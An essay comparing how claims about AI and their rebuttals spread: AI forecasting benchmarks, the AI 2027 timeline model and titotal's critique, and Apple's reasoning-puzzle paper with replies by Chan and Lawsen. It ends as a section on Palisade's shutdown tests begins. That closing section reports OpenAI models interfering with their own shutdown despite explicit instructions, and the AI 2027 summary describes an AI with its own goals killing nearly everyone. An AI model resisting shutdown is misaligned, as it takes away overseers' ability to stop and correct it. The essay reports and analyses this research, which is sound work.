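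Paleka and colleagues say the scores reported in the 2024 papers are hard to trust, but they don't claim to have refuted the papers and say they have no proof that fixing these problems would lower the scores. A later commenter on CAIS's LessWrong post recommends their paper and goes further, calling all tests on past events "dead on arrival". Paleka and colleagues instead suggest ways to improve these tests, such as searching only sources with reliable dates and leaving a gap of a few months after the training cutoff.

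### AI forecasting in 2026

Tests on future events supported FutureSearch's view of the systems available in 2024. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark paper whose authors include Halawi and Tetlock, found that expert forecasters outperformed the best language model. The paper appeared in the same month as the critique, so it was probably not a response. In Metaculus's live tournaments, a team of professional forecasters also beat a team of the best bots in all four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025.

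The gap then almost closed. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

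The summer 2026 difference is far too small to show that the professionals were better forecasters, though they took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and bots individually.

The Forecasting Research Institute, the nonprofit that produces ForecastBench's rankings, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, it reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The comparison relied on an extrapolation because the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Alexander, who had doubted FiveThirtyNine, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The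 AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions. He was less sure about conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the stock market.

Silver's estimate of 15 or 20 years therefore looks much too long, and Hendrycks was closer to the truth about where forecasting was heading. The 2024 test was still poor evidence that GPT-4o with a prompt had already reached superhuman forecasting. In 2024 FutureSearch had a commercial interest in showing that superhuman forecasting was hard, but by September 2026 it was betting on its own AI's forecasts, with a gain of 6% since June on a portfolio of $100,000.

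## The critique of the AI 2027 timeline model

Critics of AI 2027 had to examine the reasoning behind its date, because nobody in 2025 could test a forecast about 2027. Critics of CAIS's forecasting bot, by contrast, could test it on new questions. FutureSearch, which had criticized the bot, supplied one of the three forecasts that AI 2027 displayed, with a median date of 2032.

### The story and the model

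Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, published AI 2027, a story with research supplements, in April 2025 with Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates coding in early 2027. Its AI systems then improve themselves until, about a year later, they far surpass people at every mental task. After warning signs that the AI has goals of its own, a committee has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending, the company keeps going, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a bioweapon. In the other, the company pauses for a few months and ends up with an AI that serves its makers.

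The timeline model is in one of AI 2027's five supplements. It is a program of about 300 lines that estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding job the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

The AI 2027 story wasn't derived from the timeline model. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained that the team had worked on the timeline forecast fairly late, when moving the story's events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. The forecast mainly explained the team's reasoning. An error in the model weakens the evidence the website offered for the date, but doesn't make the story wrong.

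Many readers also misunderstood the date. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later. Kokotajlo put the chance of a superhuman coder at 50% by 2028, and Lifland put it at 50% by 2030. Lifland told AXRP that journalists attributed his numbers to Kokotajlo, although the graphs were labeled as his.

### How far the story spread

Within a few weeks, the authors reported almost a million visitors to the website and 166,000 viewers for their interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. They also gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo on his podcast. In May 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told Douthat that he had read Kokotajlo's paper. Lifland said the attention was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

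Some critics responded to the story itself. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that each successive passage was less likely to come true on time. For example, he doubted that AI agents would be "great" at helping with AI research by the end of 2025.

titotal, a computational physicist, had planned to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail. He changed his mind when it kept spreading, including through a YouTube video with millions of views. He then examined only the timeline model, because the whole project was too large to check.

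### A curve that reaches infinity

The model extends a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR timed people on software tasks and recorded how often AI systems completed the same tasks. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes 80% of the time. According to the AI 2027 website, METR's time horizons had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since.

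The simpler of the model's two methods extends the trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland set this threshold at 10 years and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic at 1.5 months. Each gave a probability of about 40% to exponential growth, where each doubling takes the same time, and about the same to "superexponential" growth, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. titotal objected most strongly to the superexponential curve.

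The curve starts at 15 minutes, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The second takes 4.05 months, the third about 3.65, and so on. The total time for n doublings, in months, is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9)

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so even infinitely many doublings take only 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, ten times as long as the first. The simulations start in April 2025, so the horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029. The starting value of 15 minutes doesn't appear in the formula.

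The table shows that the starting point matters little. It gives the months needed to reach Lifland's 10-year threshold, counting a year as 2,000 working hours and excluding any speedup from AI helping with research.

| Starting horizon | Steady doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter | Curve becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73.3 months | 36.9 months | 45 months |
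| 15 nanoseconds | 234.4 months | 44.8 months | 45 months |

An AI that could only do tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds would be useless, but on the superexponential curve it reaches the threshold eight months later than one that starts at 15 minutes. If task length doubled at a steady rate, it would take more than 13 years longer. A Reddit user had tried the lower starting value in the model's code, and the most common arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026.

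The date depends instead on the first doubling time and on how much shorter each doubling gets. If each took 5% less time than the last, the curve would become infinite after 90 months, in late 2032. With a 15% reduction, it would do so after 30 months, in October 2027. The model treated the first doubling time as uncertain, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months, but fixed the reduction at 10%. Lifland's update, which went online shortly before the critique, made the reduction uncertain too.

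Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues replied in December 2025 with *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They confirmed the formula but rejected the nanosecond test, arguing that how fast the horizon doubles depends on how capable the AI already is. In their view, lowering the starting horizon requires lengthening the first doubling, so that an AI that reaches a 15-minute horizon still needs 4.5 months for the next doubling. By this rule, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years.

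This answers the nanosecond test well, although the published code didn't apply the rule. It doesn't show that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The authors had two main arguments for that. The first is that an AI better than people at every task would succeed however long the task was, so its horizon would be infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so the trend must speed up at some point. The authors had mentioned this argument in April without fully endorsing it, and titotal rejected it. The second is that long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can handle a one-year project may need to learn little more for a two-year project. titotal thought the opposite was more likely for language models, because they learn from examples and the internet has far more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones.

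Even if both arguments are right, they don't show that the speedup had begun at 15 minutes. Lifland intuitively expected it to become substantial for tasks lasting weeks to months. He estimated the relative difficulty of various doublings without checking what his answers implied for the curve. His estimates made each doubling about 7% easier than the last between hours and weeks, and about 30% easier between weeks and years. He concluded that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones, but he found no better curve that was equally simple. The authors later gave superexponential growth more weight than before, so the critique did not persuade them on its central point.

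### Fit to past data

titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it matched the past. The program assumes that AI increasingly speeds up AI research, even in the case it calls exponential, so that case is superexponential as well. Run backwards, it implied that research progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made progress 3% to 30% faster.

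The cause was a bug in how the program calculated its multiplier for research speed, which started at 1.1 and reached 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrived. At the halfway point, the program took the geometric mean of the two numbers, √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Lifland had meant to average only the parts above 1 and then add 1 back, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. The bug made AI speed up research much too early in the model, and it gave multipliers below 1 before 2025, as if AI tools had slowed researchers down. Fixing it made the model's median date nine months later.

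With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve fitted METR's past data much better, but the exponential curve fitted the earliest points worse. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that the good fit was partly luck, since they hadn't checked it before publishing. Checking would have revealed the bug.

Even a good fit to the data would have been weak evidence for the model. METR had only 11 data points, and titotal drew two curves through them that looked almost identical up to 2025. By 2030, one had reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves, each with a plausible rationale, and their dates for the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. Lifland and colleagues liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have fit well on their own blog.

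The model's second method added a forecast for RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. The supplement showed a curve fitted to the scores, but the program never used it and instead relied on dates the forecasters entered for when AI would match the best people on these tasks. titotal called this a falsehood, then apologized when he found that the supplement did list those dates. He still thought the presentation was misleading, and the authors agreed that it wasn't fully clear.

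### The graph that didn't come from the model

The AI 2027 website showed a graph with a steep curve through METR's data. Scott Alexander, who had rewritten the story to make it more engaging, described the curve on his blog as AI 2027's prediction. Kokotajlo tweeted that new results seemed consistent with the curve, but that it was far too early to tell.

titotal found that the model hadn't produced this curve. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. The graph left out the two earliest data points, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and put Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. Lifland confirmed that the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the model.

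The authors later discovered that the curve didn't match its caption because of another bug. They apologized and put a revised graph on the website that included curves from the actual model. But they thought titotal had exaggerated the importance of the mistake. The published curve was higher than the model's typical path in 2025, so new results would have looked like stronger support for short timelines if the graph had shown the typical path instead.

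That is true of the new results, but it doesn't help people who used the graph to judge the model. They saw a smooth curve through past data and could easily conclude that the model had passed a test nobody had run.

### What the authors changed

Lifland replied on LessWrong on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo. He thanked titotal, admitted several mistakes and awarded him $500 from a bounty programme for finding errors. Lifland and Kokotajlo dropped one argument for the superexponential curve, about the delay between finishing a model and releasing it, which titotal had shown pointed towards slower progress. Lifland first wrote that the critique wouldn't significantly move their overall median, then edited the comment to say that it plausibly might.

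According to the full reply in December, all the corrections together moved the simpler method's median, with Lifland's parameters, from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Only the correction of the nine-month bug came directly from a mistake titotal had identified. Most of the other corrections addressed points raised by titotal or by Peter Johnson, who also received $500.

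Johnson had found problems before titotal did but never wrote a long post about them. His criticism therefore reached almost none of the public, though it got the original claim corrected. Outsiders would hardly know about it if the AI 2027 team hadn't named him.

Lifland and colleagues also announced a replacement model in December. It drops RE-Bench and combines the two earlier methods into one. Its simulations start in 2012 so that they can compare the results with the past, and a web app lets other people do the same. The model keeps the superexponential curve, with each doubling now about 8% easier than the last. In their reply, they list which of titotal's criticisms the new model addresses and credit him by name for some points that helped them develop it.

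Lifland gave his forecasts from the new model on the AXRP podcast. His median was 2032 for an "automated coder", a lower bar than a superhuman coder, and 2035 for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Kokotajlo's median for the latter had moved from 2028 to 2030. Lifland added that he might shorten his timelines again, partly because of Claude Opus 4.6. The new model differed from the original in many ways, so the critique accounts for only part of the delay.

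### Whether a poor model is better than none

titotal's conclusion went further than his technical objections. He had seen people base life decisions on AI 2027, and he thought that a model should have strong conceptual support or a good match with data before anyone did that. He recommended plans that would hold up however AI turned out, and declined to offer a forecast of his own.

Lifland replied that people can't avoid the question. Someone deciding whether to go to law school would pay a lot now for a career that lasts decades, and ignoring AI amounts to assuming it won't change that career soon. He thought a flawed model plus intuition was better than intuition alone. The authors also compared their work to military war games about Taiwan, which are useful even though nobody expects them to predict a war exactly.

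On the EA Forum, one reader answered that a bad model can be worse than none, citing the economist Paul Samuelson, who repeatedly predicted that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. On LessWrong, another reader objected to the defence that AI 2027 had the least bad model available, arguing that a forecast has to be good enough to use, however poor the alternatives are.

A program that produces a date from guessed inputs can make the guesses look like measurements. This was the more damaging part of titotal's complaint, and it holds even though Lifland is right that people have to act on some expectation about AI. In June Lifland wrote that he was hesitant to add a prominent warning because readers outside the rationalist community might then dismiss the forecast as useless. The supplement now says that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

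### From Substack to an economics blog

titotal published the critique on Substack on 19 June 2025 and crossposted it to the EA Forum and LessWrong. One EA Forum reader hoped that it would get wider coverage but was pessimistic. The post also turned up on Hacker News. Both of LessWrong's podcast feeds carried a 73-minute narration. Listeners got the whole argument but not the dozen or so original graphs, which carry much of the case about fit to past data.

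The critique may have reached its largest outside audience through the economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025). Cowen called it "excellent" and reprinted titotal's seven-point summary of the problems with the simpler method. The year before, by contrast, the blog had relayed CAIS's claim about superhuman forecasting without comment. Cowen only linked to the authors' response, which he dismissed as a "not very good non-response", although they had admitted mistakes and awarded a bounty. He also took the episode as proof that people who warn about AI doom need formal modeling and traditional peer review.

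Zvi Mowshowitz gave his newsletter's subscribers a much fuller account in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. He quoted titotal's critique at length, section by section, and judged each objection, then did the same with Lifland's first reply. He agreed that the model understated its uncertainty, that the nanosecond test exposed a real fault and that the graph was misleading. He was less troubled by the poor fit to past data, since the superexponential curve was meant to describe a future change. He thought the objections affected the estimate of how soon a superhuman coder might arrive but not the basic picture.

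Subscribers could therefore compare the claim, the critique and the reply in one place, as readers of Shah's summary of the Ngo–Yudkowsky debate could. But Shah's summary was short enough for a newsletter item, while Mowshowitz's article was very long, like the one it discussed. Subscribers who only skimmed his article would mostly have seen his complaints about tone, which come first.

Mowshowitz objected to the word "bad" in titotal's title and to similar remarks in the introduction and conclusion. He also thought that titotal was holding a forecast about AI to the standards of physics, which no such forecast could meet. He quoted Neel Nanda, who defended the title on the grounds that many people read only titles and that titotal was trying to tell a broad audience that a prestigious model didn't deserve its prestige. Mowshowitz replied that he hoped for a different goal.

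The argument continued under the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's article. One commenter thought it inconsistent to criticize titotal for caring about prestige but not AI 2027. Another replied that AI 2027 had circulated widely in draft, with discussion of technical disagreements, before any effort to publicize it. Someone asked whether those reviewers had noticed that the starting value hardly mattered. The second commenter didn't know, and said that finding out would mean searching the comments on about ten versions.

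Mowshowitz answered Cowen's call for peer review by saying that titotal's critique was the review. A reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter pointed out that peer review normally happens before publication, and that most people who would ever read AI 2027 had already read the unreviewed version.

### Readers of the story and readers of the model

| | Claim: AI 2027 | Critique: titotal's post |
|---|---|---|
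| X | at least 2 posts by the authors, views not found (October 2026) | not found (October 2026) |
| Press | several articles, total not found (October 2026) | not found (October 2026) |
| Newsletters and podcasts | 166,000 views of 1 interview (spring 2025); total not found (October 2026) | 1 newsletter, 1 blog, 1 narration, 1 interview (October 2026) |
| Discussion sites | discussed on Reddit, total not found (October 2026) | 1 Hacker News item, points not found (October 2026) |
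| Citations | not found (October 2026) | not found (October 2026) |
| Changes to the original | bug fixes, revised graph, 2 clarifying notes, new model announced (December 2025) | at least 1 correction (October 2026) |

The interview listed in the critique's column is an August 2026 episode of the podcast AXRP. Its host, Daniel Filan, had read both the critique and the December reply, and he mentioned titotal by name. Lifland said that titotal had made some good points but had been too dismissive of this kind of work.

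The critique can only have reached a small fraction of AI 2027's readers. No newspaper seems to have covered it, and people who knew AI 2027 from a video or an interview had little reason to look for it. Since 22 November 2025, the AI 2027 website has carried a note explaining that 2027 was the authors' most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. This correction may have helped people who visited the site after that, but it doesn't mention the bugs.

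The timeline model has had far fewer readers than AI 2027 itself. When titotal complained that the model had gone viral, Lifland and colleagues answered that AI 2027 had, but the timeline model hadn't. Nobody has published a count of the model's readers, but anyone willing to work through a technical supplement on AI forecasting probably follows LessWrong, Mowshowitz or Marginal Revolution, or knows someone who does. So the critique probably reached a large share of the model's readers. Anyone who opens the supplement now will find the authors' edits marked in the text.

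The AI 2027 response is fair for people who read the model, but titotal also worried about those who didn't. He suspected that the story succeeded partly because it came with serious-looking research, which most people would trust without reading. If so, the model influenced many people who never read it, and the critique had almost no way of reaching them.

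## Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking": a forum rebuttal and a joke on arXiv

titotal never turned the critique of AI 2027 into a paper, so nobody can tell whether it would have travelled further as one. A dispute from June 2025 comes closer to a comparison. Researchers at Apple claimed that AI models break down on hard puzzles, and two replies with overlapping objections came out within days. Lawrence Chan, who works at METR, wrote a long post for LessWrong. Alex Lawsen, who works at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, put a short comment on arXiv. The language model Claude Opus had written most of it, and Lawsen meant it partly as a joke. The joke got more press coverage.

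### Four puzzles and a collapse

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested "reasoning models", which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. They mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with versions that answer without this working. Ordinary maths tests may have leaked into the models' training data, so the team chose four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time:

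| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | move n disks between pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | swap n red and n blue checkers along a row with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 moves for n = 3 |
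| Blocks World | rearrange n stacked blocks into a given order | grows roughly in line with n |

Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and a program checked every move. The models could write up to 64,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure didn't help. Claude nearly always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

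### Thirteen million views

The Guardian covered the paper on 9 June in *Advanced AI suffers ‘complete accuracy collapse’ in face of complex problems* (2025), with "pretty devastating" in the subheading. Gary Marcus, who had also criticized AI 2027, wrote an essay that the Association for Computing Machinery reposted as *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* and the Guardian ran in adapted form. According to a round-up by Tsai (2025), also called *The Illusion of Thinking*, Marcus claimed well over 150,000 readers for the original essay. Specialist outlets, including MacRumors and Security Magazine, also covered the paper.

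The claim probably spread furthest on X, where Ruben Hassid, who makes a tool for writing LinkedIn posts, wrote that Apple had "just proved" that reasoning models don't reason at all and only memorize patterns. The podcast AI Explained listed his post at 13.7 million views. Hassid went well beyond the paper, which acknowledges that its puzzles are a narrow slice of reasoning tasks. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted by Daring Fireball, thought the paper's title had attracted people who already believed that language models were overhyped junk.

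### Chan's argument

Chan normally avoids commenting on new papers in public, but a tweet by Marcus about this one changed his mind. For *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* (Chan, 2025), a post of about 4,000 words, he reran part of the Tower of Hanoi test. With nine or more disks, Claude's output contained a statement that the task needed too many tokens, the correct algorithm, and then a list of wrong moves without any working. Chan thought this explained why the models wrote less on larger puzzles, and took it as a sign of good judgement. For River Crossing, his explanation was simply that Apple's boat held three people, which makes the puzzle unsolvable with six or more pairs.

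Chan's main argument doesn't depend on either explanation. He argued that even if language models can't carry out thousands of steps by hand without a mistake, this wouldn't show that they can't reason. He couldn't write out the 1,023 moves for ten disks without an error either, and would write a short program instead, as the models can. People catch balls without solving equations, and most human reasoning relies on learned rules of thumb. Chan thought the interesting question was how well a model's rules of thumb carry over to problems people care about. In *Do reasoning models really think or not?*, a VentureBeat reporter made the related point that Apple hadn't tested people on the puzzles, so it couldn't show that human accuracy wouldn't collapse as well.

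This is a good argument against the paper's broad conclusion, but Chan's explanations for the failures cover only the larger puzzles. In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues answer that the collapse on Tower of Hanoi begins at seven or eight disks, below the size at which Chan saw Claude give up. With eight disks, the first invalid move typically came around move 40 of 255. River Crossing with three pairs does have a solution, and the models mostly failed at that too.

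Chan also thought that giving the models the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi made no difference because they already knew it. Shojaee and colleagues then gave them the algorithm for Checker Jumping, which is probably less familiar, and again saw no meaningful improvement. The models were already failing at four checkers of each colour, which takes only 24 moves, so the tedium of a long list is unlikely to explain the failure.

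Some of the best evidence for Apple's side is in one of Chan's own footnotes. He noticed that models did much better at River Crossing with three pairs when he called the puzzle by a common name, such as "missionaries and cannibals". They sometimes gave the right answer even when their working hadn't reached it, which suggests that they had memorized it. Podcast listeners may not have heard this, because LessWrong's narrations can leave out footnotes.

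The experiments therefore support a narrower claim than the one that spread. The reasoning models of early 2025 made mistakes in fairly short procedures, and sometimes relied on memory when they seemed to be working out an answer. Tests on four puzzles can't show whether this is a "fundamental" barrier that will also limit future models.

### What the joke got right and wrong

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, also correctly pointed out the impossible River Crossing puzzles. He added an objection to Blocks World that Chan hadn't made. The instructions asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than any valid one, but the scoring program accepted any valid solution. The models may have tried to meet a requirement that didn't affect their score.

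His argument about output limits was much weaker. The first version assumed that a model had to repeat its whole list of moves at every step. The text would then grow with the square of the number of moves, and a model would run out of room at six or seven disks, close to where Apple saw the collapse. But commenters pointed out that on large puzzles the models simply write one final list. At Lawsen's corrected rate of 10 tokens per move, that list is far shorter:

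| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the final list |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

The full solution for eight disks fits easily within a limit of 64,000 tokens, but the one for 13 doesn't. Lawsen corrected the calculation and kept his conclusion, now arguing that the models had cut their answers short before reaching the limit. He cited an output, posted on X, that broke off "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain an unfinished list, but not an invalid move near the start of the 255-move solution for eight disks.

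Lawsen also showed that small errors add up, so a model that gets each token right 99.99% of the time has less than a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake. This doesn't fully explain the collapse either. If Claude solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, 90% of the time and its error rate per move stayed the same, it would solve the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, about 42% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues found almost no correct solutions in its working for eight disks.

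In Lawsen's experiment, several models wrote a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. He reported very high accuracy but ran too few trials for a proper statistical test. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models had probably seen such programs in training, and compared using one to taking a calculus exam with software. The developer Colin Cornaby, quoted in Tsai's round-up, joked that the models did great "if you remove the reasoning from the reasoning test".

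Chan called the comment "quite sloppy" in a footnote. He objected to two unsupported claims about how hard the puzzles are for computers in general, and thought one of them was flatly wrong. The revised comment contains neither claim and thanks Chan, among others, so he seems to have helped correct it. The revision also says that the first version's formulas used twice as many tokens per move as its text stated. The reference list still gives Apple's paper the arXiv number of a paper about DeepSeek-R1, so a database that matches references by number could credit the citation to the wrong paper.

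People blamed Claude for the errors, but Lawsen wrote that a human reader of the draft had suggested the assumption about repeated lists. He originally listed Claude as first author, under the name "C. Opus", but removed the name because arXiv doesn't allow AI authors.

### How the joke spread

On 13 June, 9to5Mac called the comment a "detailed rebuttal" in *New paper pushes back on Apple's LLM 'reasoning collapse' study* (2025). The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World covered it the same day, and Fudzilla was still treating it as a serious critique on 16 June. VentureBeat reported that asking for a program had "eliminated the collapse entirely", but omitted Lawsen's warning about the small number of trials. The newsletter AI Central called the comment Anthropic's rebuttal, apparently because Anthropic makes Claude.

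Lawsen then explained on his Substack what had happened. *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral* (Kellogg, 2025) quotes him as saying he had intended "obvious satire". He realized he had "messed up" after a researcher told him that conference reviewers regularly see submissions of about the same quality as his. According to The Decoder, he told readers that going viral had been "kind of scary".

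This explanation reached only some of the comment's readers. By 19 June, an opinion piece in RCR Wireless had mentioned that the comment was apparently a joke. But on 25 July, Tsai's round-up still credited it to "Anthropic and Open Philanthropy" and quoted it without any warning.

People who knew the comment was a joke could wrongly conclude that none of its criticisms were valid. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus called it an "error-ridden joke" and complained that people were still sharing it. The Decoder wrote that Lawsen had never intended it as a genuine rebuttal. Both descriptions fit Lawsen's account, but the comment was right that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. The Decoder also covered Chan's post at length but left out his point about River Crossing, so its readers learned about the comment's many mistakes without learning that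 this criticism was correct.

### What Apple changed

The Apple researchers responded to the critics in a revised paper. It drops River Crossing with six or more pairs and Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. It also includes an appendix that answers five criticisms and a new experiment that removes the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words. The model's accuracy still collapsed on every puzzle, so randomness wasn't the main cause.

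The revision's wording is also slightly milder. Accuracy collapsed "to zero" in the June introduction, as quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, but to "near-zero" in the revision. The abstract on Apple's page for the paper raises "crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities", and the revised abstract drops "crucial" and "true". The revision keeps the title and the remark about fundamental barriers.

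These corrections appear in the paper itself, but outside readers would struggle to trace them to a critic. The appendix names nobody, and the reference list includes neither Chan nor Lawsen. An X user known as scaling01 had also pointed out the output limit, in posts that Lawsen drew on. The appendix also doesn't plainly state that the larger River Crossing puzzles were impossible. It explains that they would need a boat that holds four, which "fundamentally changes the problem structure".

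Reasoning models have improved much since then. In July 2025, Google announced that a version of Gemini had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, but describes the science of AI reasoning as still far from settled. Neither result shows whether a model can write out 255 moves without an error, so Apple's measurements may have been sound for the models it tested. Hassid's version of the claim, that such models only memorize patterns, is now much harder to defend.

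### Comparing the two replies

In this table, "not counted" leaves the number open.

| | Claim: Apple's paper | Chan's forum post | Lawsen's arXiv comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 13.7 million views, 1 post about it (undated) | not counted | at least 1 thread, views not counted (October 2026) |
| Press | at least 9 articles (October 2026) | at least 1 article (October 2026) | at least 5 articles (October 2026) |
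| Newsletters and podcasts | at least 4 newsletters and 1 podcast (October 2026) | 1 narration (October 2026) | at least 2 newsletters (October 2026) |
| Discussion sites | 56 points on Hacker News for an essay about it (February 2026) | not counted | not counted |
| Citations | not counted | not counted | not counted |
| Changes to the original | puzzles removed, appendix added, wording softened (October 2026) | 2 clarifying notes (October 2026) | token estimate corrected, Claude removed as author (October 2026) |

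The 34-minute narration came out on 17 June under Chan's username, LawrenceC. Counting by title would overstate the comment's coverage, because the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge used the same title for a different article.

The comment got about five times as many press articles as Chan's post, although the post was the more careful critique. Being on arXiv probably helped. 9to5Mac and VentureBeat both introduced the comment as a "new paper", and reporters are unlikely to describe a LessWrong post that way. Journalists can also easily present one paper answering another as a dispute between researchers.

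But the two replies differed in too many other ways for us to measure arXiv's effect. Lawsen's title made fun of Apple's, and his comment was only a few pages long. It also seemed to show an AI defending other AIs, and VentureBeat stressed that a reasoning model had co-written it. A four-page LessWrong post with the same title and co-author might have done just as well. Timing is a less likely explanation, since the comment is dated 10 June and Chan finished his post the next day.

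VentureBeat's article also shows that critics can reach the press without arXiv. It devoted several paragraphs to X threads, including scaling01's, and didn't mention Chan or LessWrong. Chan had chosen to write a long post instead of a few tweets, which gave him room to test Apple's explanation but left reporters with much more to read than a thread or a four-page comment.

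## Shutdown resistance: Palisade's finding and Google DeepMind's forum reply

Palisade Research, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reported that some models interfere with attempts to shut them down so that they can finish a task. In the summer of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, posted a critique of this finding on the Alignment Forum. Reporters know Google DeepMind, but most had probably never heard of Lawrence Chan or Alex Lawsen when the two replied to Apple.

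### What Palisade reported

Palisade gave each model a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the model received a notice that asking for the next problem would shut down its computer. The model could allow the shutdown and leave the problems unfinished, or interfere and carry on. In the first experiments, OpenAI's o3 interfered in 79 of 100 runs.

Palisade then added an instruction to "allow yourself to be shut down". Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time, but three OpenAI models still sometimes interfered. A Bengali article in Kishor Alo reports that Codex-mini did so in 12 runs out of 100, o3 in seven and o4-mini in one.

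These rates are low, but Palisade stressed that the behaviour was new. In a tweet quoted by Futurism, it wrote that, as far as it knew, nobody had previously seen AI models prevent their own shutdown despite explicit instructions to the contrary. Palisade announced the result on X on 24 May 2025, according to Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down*. The Independent also covered it, and Kishor Alo reported in Bengali that Elon Musk reacted with the single word "concerning". Kishor Alo's article also listed Claude and Gemini among the models that disobeyed, so it probably mixed runs with and without the added instruction.

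Some people objected that Palisade had given the models two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. In response, Palisade tested four clearer prompts and reported the results on 5 July. The strongest prompt said that allowing the shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". The models resisted less with the clearer prompts, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often interfered with the shutdown. Codex-mini interfered in 47% of runs even when the prompt told it to accept the shutdown with the task unfinished.

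Palisade had also moved the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, the text a developer uses to set up a model before the user writes anything. This made the models resist more often. OpenAI trains its models to put developers' instructions ahead of users', so they should have resisted less often.

Palisade wrote that it couldn't say for certain why the models resisted and that current models posed no significant threat. But when Palisade told the models they would never run again, resistance rose substantially in every model it tested. It added that the models had probably recognized this scenario as fiction.

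nostalgebraist, who had called the GPT-3 paper disappointing five years earlier, offered another explanation in the comments on Palisade's LessWrong post. Developers train reasoning models on tasks with automatic grading, and the models may act as if a grader were always watching. nostalgebraist therefore rewrote the prompt so that the model would earn points for accepting the shutdown. In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini never resisted and Codex-mini resisted once. Adding the warning that the model would never run again made little difference. A survival instinct that gives way whenever the task requires it, nostalgebraist argued, isn't really a survival instinct.

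### DeepMind reads Gemini's reasoning

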